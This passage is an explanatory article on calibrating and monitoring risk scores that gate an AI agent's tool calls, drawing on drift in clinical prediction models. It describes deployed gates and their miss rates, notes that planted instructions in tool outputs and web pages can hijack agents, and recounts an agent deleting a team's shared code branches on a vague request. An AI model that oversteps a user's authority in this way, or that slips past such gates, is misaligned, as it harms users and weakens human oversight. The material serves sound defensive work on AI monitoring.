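# Keeping risk scores for AI agent actions calibrated after deployment

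## Risk scores for agent actions, and what calibration means

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a database. Each proposed call, with its arguments, is an action. Actions can delete files, leak passwords or spend money, so operators often place a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate checks each action before it runs and allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person or a slower check. Some gates rely on an action-risk score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the action is harmful.

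Developers fit a risk score to records of past actions. The score is calibrated when it matches observed frequencies, so that about 5% of the actions scored at 5% prove harmful. After launch, changes in the agent's model, tools, tasks and users can make the estimates wrong. Clinical risk models have the same problem. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024) report in *Perioperative risk scores* that EuroSCORE, a score for heart surgery, came to predict more than twice as many deaths as occurred.

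### One tool call

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log in which a user asked its coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work on the same code, some on the user's machine and others on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern matching the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches. Anthropic designed its gate to block this action because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

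An action is harmful if it does damage or exceeds what the user authorised, as judged by a rule the operator wrote in advance. The delete command alone isn't enough to tell whether it is harmful, because the same command would have been fine if the user had meant the shared branches. A gate has to act before anyone knows whether the action is harmful, which is why it needs an estimated probability.

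Anthropic's gate outputs verdicts instead of probabilities. A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, checks each action that reaches it, and a slower model rechecks whatever the filter flags. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that the gate blocks, and a false-negative rate, the share of harmful actions that it allows. The fast filter alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real calls and a false-negative rate of 6.6% on 52 real overreaching actions. Adding the slower model cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the false-negative rate to 17%. In a gate that outputs verdicts, the decision to accept this trade-off is part of the classifier's design.

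With a score, the operator can make the tradeoff explicit by choosing a threshold. The gate does not automatically allow actions that score at or above it. *CORA* (2026), a design for agents that operate a phone through its screen, uses a separate model to give each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1. The action runs only if its score is at or below the threshold.

### Where the threshold comes from

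Suppose that escalating an action causes a loss of c, mostly a reviewer's time, and that allowing a harmful one causes a loss of L. If escalation always catches the harm, then allowing an action with probability p of being harmful causes an average loss of pL, while escalating it causes a loss of c. Escalation therefore gives the smaller average loss when p exceeds c/L.

This is a special case of the rule that Elkan (2001) derived in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any two-way decision with unequal costs. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model agents. Under its rule, an agent escalates when the estimated probability that it is right falls below 1 − c/L. The paper proves that no other threshold gives as low an expected cost, provided the estimate is calibrated.

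In the running example, a gate scores 10,000 calls a week, of which 1%, or 100, are harmful. Escalating a call carries a loss of 1 unit and allowing a harmful action carries a loss of 20, so the threshold for escalation is 1/20, or 0.05. This means the operator is willing to have reviewers look at up to 19 harmless calls for each harmful one they stop. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) attaches the same exchange rate to a 5% threshold in medicine. Each week the operator also draws 400 calls at random and has someone judge them carefully afterwards. On average, four of them are harmful.

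Real losses differ from action to action. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. Similarly, an agent action that could destroy a production database should have a larger L, and so a lower threshold, than one that could overwrite a scratch file. The running example keeps L fixed for simplicity.

The assumption that escalation catches the harm is shakier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission prompts during a coding session. Only 13.6% blocked it. If reviewers catch a fraction q of the harm, the expected loss from escalating becomes c + (1 − q)pL, and escalation is worthwhile only when p exceeds c/(qL). With q at 0.136, the threshold in the running example rises from 0.05 to 0.37. Among testers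 who had already answered 50 or more prompts, the share who blocked the command fell to about 5%, which puts the threshold at 1, so escalating to such a reviewer would never be worthwhile. The testers were not working on their own code and may have cared less than an owner would. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and a second check that good would put the threshold at 0.056, close to the original 0.05.

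### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

The rule compares a score with a ratio of costs, so the score's numerical value has to be right. A score can fail at this while sorting actions very well. Suppose the week's 10,000 calls fall into five groups, and two scores are available:

| Calls | Harmful | Observed rate | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 7 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
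| 500 | 15 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 400 | 40 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Score B is a tenth of Score A for every call, so both put the calls in the same order. They therefore have the same discrimination, which is how well a score ranks harmful actions above harmless ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the c statistic, also called the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful call scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Both scores have a c statistic of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

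With a threshold of 0.05, a gate using score A escalates 500 calls and catches 70 of the week's 100 harmful calls. The weekly cost is 1,100, made up of 500 for reviews and 600 from harm. Score B never reaches 0.05, so the gate escalates nothing and lets all 100 harmful calls through. That costs 2,000 a week, the same as having no gate.

Medicine has a well-documented example of this. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart-disease risk, which earlier researchers had tested on two million patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with c statistics of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. NICE Framingham was the worse guide to treatment, despite its marginally better ranking, because it overestimated risk. At the customary 20% threshold, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for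 QRISK2.

Calibration without discrimination is no use either. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that assigns everyone the average rate. In the running example, every call would score 0.01, which is perfectly calibrated overall but never high enough to escalate anything.

### Measuring calibration

The simplest measure is the ratio of observed to expected harms, where the expected number is the sum of the scores. Score A's values add up to 100 and Score B's to 10, so with 100 harmful calls observed, the ratios are 1 and 10. A ratio above 1 means the scores are too low. Some authors report the inverse, so readers may want to check which number a published ratio is divided by.

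The calibration intercept and slope come from a small regression of outcomes on scores. Both use log-odds: a probability p has odds p/(1 − p), and its log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of those odds. To get the intercept, the analyst fits

logit(probability of harm) = a + logit(score)

and reads off a. The target is 0, and a positive value means that the scores are too low overall. If every action's true odds are double what its score implies, a is the logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

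For the slope, the analyst lets the score's coefficient vary as well:

logit(probability of harm) = a + b × logit(score)

The target for the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, too high for risky actions and too low for safe ones, while a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. For example, if calls scoring 0.30 prove harmful 20% of the time and calls scoring 0.001 prove harmful 0.3% of the time, the slope through those two points is about 0.73. Overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its training data, typically pushes the slope below 1.

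A calibration curve plots the observed frequency of harm against the score, and a well-calibrated score follows the diagonal. The curve shows more than the intercept and slope alone, but it needs more data. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without, and they consider it defensible to use only the intercept and slope for smaller samples. The random audit in the running example finds four harmful calls a week, so it would need about 50 weeks to collect 200.

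The Brier score is the average squared difference between the risk score and the outcome, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. It measures ranking and calibration together, and lower is better. Its size depends heavily on how common harm is, so it needs to be compared with a baseline. At a harm rate of 1%, for example, giving every action a risk score of 0.01 already produces a Brier score of 0.0099.

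Expected calibration error (ECE) is probably the most common calibration measure in machine-learning papers. To compute it, the analyst sorts the actions into bins by score, takes the absolute gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the actions. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists seven faults in ECE. The most important here is that ECE depends on the scale of the probabilities. If most scores are around 0.001 and the true rate is 0.01, those scores are too low by a factor of ten, but ECE is still tiny.

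| Measure | Score A | Score B | Constant 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c statistic | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Observed/expected | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0087 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Weekly cost | 1,100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Score B has an ECE of only 0.009, although it is useless at the operator's threshold. Even a score of zero for every call would have an ECE of only 0.01. When harm is rare, any score that stays low is almost guaranteed to have a low ECE, so the operator can learn almost nothing from it.

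*NEXUS* (2026) scores an agent's whole plans instead of single calls and uses the score to decide how far to escalate. A simple correction to the raw scores cut their ECE by a factor of about 6.5. But the benchmark was synthetic and had 428 cases, about 64 of them in the test set. Raising the two thresholds from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.75 and 0.70 left F1, a common summary of detection accuracy, unchanged, which suggests that few plans scored between the old and new thresholds. The study is evidence that the correction helped on that benchmark, but it is weak evidence about scores near 0.05 in a deployment where 1% of actions are harmful.

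Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred language models' estimates of their own accuracy on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 38 percentage points too low in one set of loan decisions and 27 points too high in one set of comments. An action-risk score could be just as wrong about shell commands and database queries even if its overall ratio of observed to expected harms was 1.

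### How a calibrated score goes wrong

Suppose Score A is right at launch, and then every action's odds of harm double. The gate should now escalate an action if its new odds are at least 1 to 19, a probability of 0.05. An action exactly at that threshold had old odds of 1 to 38, so its score is still 1/39, or about 0.026. The right threshold on the old scale has therefore fallen from 0.05 to about 0.026, and a gate still set at 0.05 wrongly allows every action that scores between the two.

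In the table above, those are the 500 calls that score 0.03. Their true risk is now 5.8%, so about 29 of them are harmful instead of 15. Allowing them costs about 580 units a week, while reviewing them would cost 500. The stale threshold wastes only about 80 units because allowing and reviewing cost nearly the same for calls close to the threshold. The waste grows with the size of the error and the number of calls in the gap. Score B, which is wrong by a factor of ten, wastes 900 units.

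As Flores and colleagues point out, a gate with a single fixed threshold of 0.05 only needs actions scoring above 0.05 to carry more than 5% risk and those scoring below it to carry less. An operator who thinks the odds of harm might double needs the launch scores to be accurate from 0.026 to 0.05, because doubling the odds raises a 2.6% risk to about 5%.

Drift is the general name for such changes after fitting. It can affect the mix of actions, the rate of harm, or the relation between an action's features and harm.

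The mix of actions changes when, say, a company that used its agent to edit code starts using it for database maintenance too. Each kind of call is as risky as before, but deletions are more common. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) calls this covariate shift, the standard term in machine learning, while clinical researchers call it case-mix shift. A score that was right for every kind of call would stay right. But in practice, *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) explains, a model fitted to limited data tends to be most accurate where those data were plentiful, and the agent's new work may involve calls that were rare in them.

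If attackers start planting hidden instructions in web pages twice as often, the rate of harm rises, but the hijacked calls look the same as before. This is called label shift, or prior probability shift. Elkan proved that the correct adjustment multiplies every action's odds of harm by the same factor. A rise in the overall rate from 1% to about 2% doubles those odds. The shift leaves the c statistic and both error rates unchanged, so an operator who watches only those measures won't notice it.

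The relation between features and harm changes when the company stops its nightly backups of a database. The agent issues the same deletions in the same proportions, but a mistaken deletion that staff could once undo is now permanent. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) calls this concept shift and gives the example of a chest X-ray pattern that doctors would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might label COVID-19 afterwards. Multiplying all the odds by one factor cannot correct the agent's risk scores, because only the deletions have become more dangerous.

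If an audit finds twice the expected number of harms, any of these changes, or several at once, could be the cause. In Swedish records of heart-attack patients from 2009 to 2017, Elayan and colleagues found that both the mix of patients and the rate of later cardiac arrest had changed.

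## How clinical risk models lose calibration after deployment

Hospitals have the longest record of how risk scores perform after fitting. They keep data on who died or fell ill, so researchers can compare an old, unchanged model's predictions with outcomes year by year.

### Ranking holds while the probabilities drift

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) studied models that predict which hospital patients will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They fitted seven models to 2003 admissions at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals and tested each one on the following nine years. Some were regressions, which add up weighted risk factors. The others included a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a neural network.

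All seven models kept ranking patients about as well as before, with c statistics of roughly 0.75, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023). But all seven overestimated the risk. The regression models' error grew over time, while the error of the random forest and the neural network stayed small and steady.

The main reason seems to be that kidney injury became rarer, falling from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%. If a model's average prediction had stayed at 7.7%, its ratio of observed to expected cases would have dropped to 0.81, a modest error. Assuming the odds fell by the same factor for everyone, a doctor who wanted to act at a true risk of 5% should have waited for a score of about 6%. Davis and colleagues link the differences between model types to changes in how strongly individual risk factors predicted kidney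 injury.

The evidence is mixed on whether flexible models are generally more resistant to drift. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* covers the same comparison in VA hospitals and adds a second outcome, death within 30 days of admission. For that outcome, a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which shrinks the weights towards zero to limit overfitting, drifted about as little as the random forest. A review, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression drifted less than the tree-based models. In later data it kept a slope near 1, while the tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. An operator probably can't avoid drift by picking the right type of model.

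EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery score, drifted much further. Its developers collected their data in eight European countries between September and December 1995, according to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*. Van Calster and colleagues give its later results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, beginning in 2001. That year, the average predicted risk of death was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths roughly halved, from 0.73 to 0.37. The c statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

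The death rate fell by only about a third over those years, so anyone tracking it alone would have underestimated the drift. The rest of the drift came from higher predictions, because surgeons were operating on patients with more risk factors. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* shows the same pattern in a national series from 2002 to 2016. Among patients in their seventies, the average EuroSCORE rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. Better care may have both lowered mortality and raised the average score, by making surgeons more willing to operate on frail patients.

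The replacement, EuroSCORE II, arrived in 2012, about 13 years after the original. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, use this delay to argue for continuous monitoring, since bad predictions may harm patients before anyone revises the model. They also point out that a new model can be out of date on its first day. If the event rate changes steadily during five years of data collection, the fitted model matches the rate from the middle of that period rather than the end.

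Drift can also be sudden. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined the VA's Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which estimates a patient's probability of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The VA calculates it every week for more than five million veterans. The study used the original formula to score each veteran once every December from 2016 to 2020, and checked outcomes the following March. The average prediction stayed between 3.7% and 3.9%. The observed rate was 3.8% or 3.9% for the first three years, then 3.1% and 3.0% in the last two, so the ratio of observed to expected events fell from about 1.0 to 0.8 in a single year.

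Kolla and colleagues link the change to the COVID-19 pandemic, which reduced hospital admissions and moved many appointments to the telephone. That may not be the whole explanation, because most of the drop already appeared in outcomes measured in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached American hospitals. Whatever the cause, a yearly check could have missed the change for months. Davis and colleagues likewise concluded that hospitals should update models in response to rapid drift, not only once or twice a year.

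### Why the curve moves

In the simplest case, the event rate falls and everyone's odds shrink by the same factor. The whole calibration curve then drops below the diagonal. The calibration intercept becomes negative and the slope stays at 1. If the odds fell by as much as the VA's kidney-injury rates imply, a score of 5% would correspond to a true risk of 4%, and a score of 30% to about 25%.

Changes in treatment are usually less even. Suppose better surgery halves the odds of death for patients scored at 20% and does nothing for patients scored at 2%. The true risk at a score of 20% is now 11%, and the slope through those two points falls from 1 to about 0.72. The top of the curve sags while the bottom stays where it was. EuroSCORE's errors were partly of this kind: *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* attributes its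 overestimates to improving surgical care and notes that they were worst for high-risk patients. (Treatment prompted by the score itself causes a further problem, because it prevents some of the events that the score correctly predicted.)

A change in patient mix, like a change in the mix of agent actions, doesn't shift the calibration curve if the model's risk estimates are correct for every kind of case. The c statistic may still change, because it depends on how varied the patients are. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres. At the specialist cancer centres, 26% of tumours were malignant, compared with 10% at the others. The models' c statistics ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the specialist centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

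A model loses calibration when new patients differ in a way it doesn't account for. *Against reflexive recalibration* gives the example of CHARGE-AF, a risk score for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Its developers fitted it to people living in the community, and it underestimated risk when researchers applied it to the records of a large teaching hospital, whose patients had a higher underlying risk. Underestimation like this lifts the calibration curve above the diagonal and makes the intercept positive. If the model is wrong about only one group of patients, the curve bends only at the scores where that group is common.

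Records can change even when patients and treatments don't. Jenkins and colleagues cite a study in which changes in how staff measured risk factors caused miscalibration in nine real examples. Predictions can get worse even when measurement becomes more careful. If a model is fitted to hasty blood-pressure readings, the noise in them hides part of the link between blood pressure and illness, so the model gives blood pressure too little weight. If nurses later take careful readings, its predictions stay too close to the average risk and the calibration slope rises above 1. A model fitted to careful readings and later given hasty ones makes predictions that are too extreme, and its slope falls below 1.

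The meaning of an entry in a patient's record can also change. *Against reflexive recalibration* points out that some clinical records mention a relative's cancer only if the relative died of it. A model fitted to those records would treat any family history as a sign of aggressive disease. At a hospital that records every case, the model would overestimate the risk for many patients, and the upper part of the calibration curve would tend to fall.

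Changes in how staff record the outcome mostly affect the intercept. Van Calster and colleagues mention a review of 27 delirium studies that used different assessment methods and assessed patients anywhere from once to several times a day. As a result, the reported incidence varied widely. A hospital that starts checking more often will find more delirium, and its old risk score will look too low. The same could happen to an agent's risk score if reviewers became stricter about what counts as exceeding the user's instructions.

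Some models depend on the recording process more than their developers intended. In another of Van Calster and colleagues' examples, a deep-learning model detected hip fractures on X-rays with a c statistic of 0.78. When researchers compared only patients who were alike in age, sex and similar characteristics, the c statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched cases on details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing, so a model like this could fail when a hospital buys new scanners.

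A model can also stay calibrated when its inputs change noticeably. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* describes a deployed model that identifies patients who might benefit from a conversation about end-of-life care. During the pandemic it identified far fewer high-risk patients, perhaps because doctors ordered fewer laboratory tests, yet neither calibration nor discrimination declined markedly. So a sudden fall in the number of flagged cases is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the probabilities are wrong.

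These causes often act together. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* describes how the VA recalibrates its model of inpatient deaths every year to allow for changes in diagnosis, coding, treatment and outcomes. The VA doesn't try to separate the causes before it recalibrates.

### Drift or a poor first fit

A model can also be badly calibrated from the start, and a single test at a later date or in a different hospital can't distinguish this from drift. A thyroid cancer study shows how easily the two get confused. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on 212 patients at a hospital in Nanjing to predict which patients' cancers would become resistant to radioactive iodine, a standard treatment. They then tested it on 90 other patients from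 the same hospital and 122 from a second.

| | Same hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (with resistant cancer) | 90 (14) | 122 (18) |
| c statistic | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Average predicted risk | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| Observed rate | 15.6% | 14.8% |
| Observed/expected | 2.129 | 0.613 |
| Calibration slope | 0.366 | 0.304 |

The calibration slope was already 0.366 at the hospital where the researchers trained the model, so its predictions were far too extreme from the beginning. Overfitting is a plausible reason, since the training data contained only 32 resistant cancers and the researchers considered 12 predictors. Someone who read only the right-hand column could conclude that a good model had lost its calibration in the move.

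Moving the model to the second hospital did, however, turn predictions that were too low on average into predictions that were too high, even though the observed rate hardly changed. The difference in patient mix probably explains much of this. The model's second most influential predictor, a mutation in the promoter of the TERT gene, was present in 24% of patients at the second hospital but only 2% of the test patients at the first. Follow-up at the second hospital was also about half as long, so some cancers there may not have had time to become resistant. With only 18 events, the estimates are very uncertain.

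Larger studies confirm that calibration can vary widely from place to place. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of a model for COVID-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The 95% prediction interval for the observed-to-expected ratio in a new group ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model might have seen less than a quarter of the predicted deaths, or almost twice as many. The interval for the c statistic was also wide, from 0.63 to 0.87, so a model that ranks patients well in one place may not do so in another.

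The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known failure of a deployed risk score, and the failure seems to have come mostly from a poor initial fit. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found a c statistic of 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The model was also poorly calibrated, as HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) notes.

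The hospitalisations in that test ran from December 2018 to October 2019, at least three years after Epic's data ended, so some drift is possible. But the VA models and EuroSCORE kept their ability to rank patients through a decade of drift, whereas Epic's model ranked patients badly within about two years of its release. Its design also had obvious faults. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers objects that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model was partly detecting what doctors had already noticed.

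The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. Epic replied to the 2021 study that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms, as quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms for any score, but it also misses more cases, and changing the threshold doesn't improve how the score ranks patients.

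Epic released a redesigned version in 2022 that each hospital could tune to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with c statistics between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. This supports the view that design was the main problem, but it doesn't settle the question because the new version also benefited from local data.

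Even after local tuning, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At those thresholds, 13% of the visits flagged at Michigan and 25% of those flagged at Emory involved sepsis. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. An operator who uses another company's threshold to gate an agent's actions could likewise catch fewer risky actions than intended.

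### Effects on care

Much less is known about how miscalibration affects patients. Kolla and colleagues note that few earlier studies of drift examined its effect on clinical decisions and outcomes, and their own study comes closer than most. VA offices treat veterans in the top tenth of CAN scores as high-risk. The share of this group who were later hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3% over the study period, which the researchers calculate as 18,288 additional false positives.

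The proportion of correct flags fell by about 22%, but hospitalisations and deaths had themselves become about 21% rarer, and the highest-scoring tenth of patients still accounted for 48% of them. The ranking was therefore about as good as before. False positives increased because the VA flags a tenth of its patients every year, whatever their risk. Kolla and colleagues acknowledge that recalibrating the probabilities wouldn't have helped, because it leaves everyone's rank the same. A gate that always escalated the riskiest 5% of an agent's actions would have the same weakness. Reviewers would have a steady workload, but the risk at the cut-off could double or halve without anyone noticing.

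The drift also distorted a measure of the quality of care. Some VA offices track the percentage of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit, which aims to relieve the burden of serious illness. That figure barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but the proportion of false positives among the veterans who had a visit rose from 61% to 69%. Ravi Parikh, the study's senior author, warns in HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* that this could mislead policymakers about the quality of care. He also says that palliative care can help people who are not about to die, so a false positive doesn't necessarily mean a patient was harmed.

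For sepsis models, the visible harm is lost staff time. Wong and colleagues calculate that clinicians using the new Epic model would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. Kolla and colleagues mention a widely used sepsis algorithm that produced more alerts early in the pandemic and probably disrupted care. Neither study measured whether patients died or recovered as a result.

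Nearly all the evidence on drift is retrospective. Davis and colleagues built their models for research and ran them on old records, so the predictions did not affect anyone's treatment. Wong and colleagues collected scores as live systems produced them, but did not design their study to measure deaths. Many other models lack basic checks. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* cites an earlier review which found that machine-learning models for kidney injury were rarely tested on outside data and that their developers seldom reported calibration.

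## Fitting the first score and threshold

An operator can't tell drift from a poor first fit unless the score was accurate at launch. Operators of agents often have no numerical score to start from, because the gates that Anthropic and OpenAI have built into their coding agents produce verdicts and risk levels.

### What deployed gates produce

Auto mode, the gate in Anthropic's Claude Code, handles actions in three tiers. The first allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, plus whatever the user's settings permit. Auto mode ignores any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the check. The second tier allows edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks,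 found a much higher false-negative rate than Anthropic's, particularly because of these unchecked edits.

Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and file operations outside the project, goes to the third tier, the two-stage classifier. The fast filter outputs a single yes or no, and the slower model reasons about the same input before it decides. Both receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't influence the classifier, and removes tool outputs because attackers can plant instructions in them. After a block, the agent can try another approach, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user.

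Anthropic measured the full classifier's error rates in March 2026, but one is much more precise than the other. The 0.4% false-positive rate has a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% false-negative rate presumably means nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. With 100 harmful calls a week, as in the running example, the gate might let through anywhere from about nine to 30 of them. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harm that nobody noticed. A larger test with 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data found a miss rate of 5.7%, which is more precise but less informative about ordinary overreach.

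In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves or denies requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer denied seven of those. In a synthetic test, it denied 90.3% of overreaching actions. Unlike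 Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer receives tool outputs, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. This gives it more evidence but also exposes it more to planted instructions.

In *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, a March 2026 change to the Codex source code, an early version of this reviewer gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the gate approves the action if the score is below 80. If the review fails or times out, the score is set to 100. Nothing in the code connects a score of 80 to an observed frequency of harm. By April, the output fields listed in *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026) were a risk level, from low to critical, and a separate level for how clearly the user had authorised the action. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently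 authorised it.

### Turning a verdict into a probability

A verdict becomes a probability once the operator knows how often harmful and harmless actions receive it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm after the verdict = odds before × (share of harmful actions with that verdict ÷ share of harmless actions with it)

Auto mode's two stages give three possible results. The table below applies its March error rates to the running example, in which 100 of 10,000 calls are harmful, assuming that Anthropic's test actions resemble the operator's.

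| Result | Share of harmful calls | Share of harmless calls | Calls per week | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter allows | 6.6% | 91.5% | 9,065 | 0.07% |
| Filter flags, slower model allows | 10.4% | 8.1% | 812 | 1.3% |
| Both block | 83% | 0.4% | 123 | 68% |

With a threshold of 5%, the operator would allow the middle group, as auto mode does. If the operator considered a harmful action 100 times as bad as a review, instead of 20 times, the threshold would be 1% and the operator would send the group's 812 calls to a reviewer. The group would also cross the 5% threshold if the overall rate of harm rose from 1% to about 4%, although the verdicts would look the same. The group's 10.4% share is based on five or six of Anthropic's 52 actions, so an operator would want to check it against local data.

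The more direct method is to take a random sample of past actions, label each one as harmful or not, and calculate the fraction that were harmful at each risk level. If 12 of 200 "medium" actions were harmful, a medium rating gets a score of 0.06. Finding no harmful actions among 300 doesn't justify a score of zero, because the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

If the gate's model outputs a number, such as the old Codex score, the operator can treat it as a raw score and fit a curve from it to the observed frequency of harm. If the model answers only yes or no but the operator can see its token probabilities, a natural raw score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The curve should be fitted on labelled actions that the developers didn't use to build the scorer, because a model's scores usually look better on its training data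 than on new cases.

### Three fitting methods

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. For a raw score s, the calibrated probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·s)))

The analyst chooses a and b to minimise the log loss over the labelled actions,

−Σ [y·log(p) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. If s is the log-odds of an existing score, this is the same regression that measures the calibration intercept and slope, and the analyst now uses it to correct the score. Score B in the running example, which was a tenth of the right value everywhere, needs an a of about 2.4 with b left at 1. That moves its top three groups from 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 to about 0.03, 0.10 and 0.25. The gate then escalates the same 500 calls as it would with Score A.

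The precision of the fit depends mainly on the number of harmful actions in the sample. With b held at 1 and harm rare, the standard error of a is roughly one over the square root of that number. A typical week's audit in the running example finds four harmful actions, which leaves the odds uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction (two standard errors). With 25 harmful actions, which take about six weeks to collect, the factor is 1.5, and with 100 it is 1.2. Estimating b as well requires harmful actions spread over a range of scores.

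Isotonic regression drops the S-shape and assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower risk. It looks for the function m that minimises

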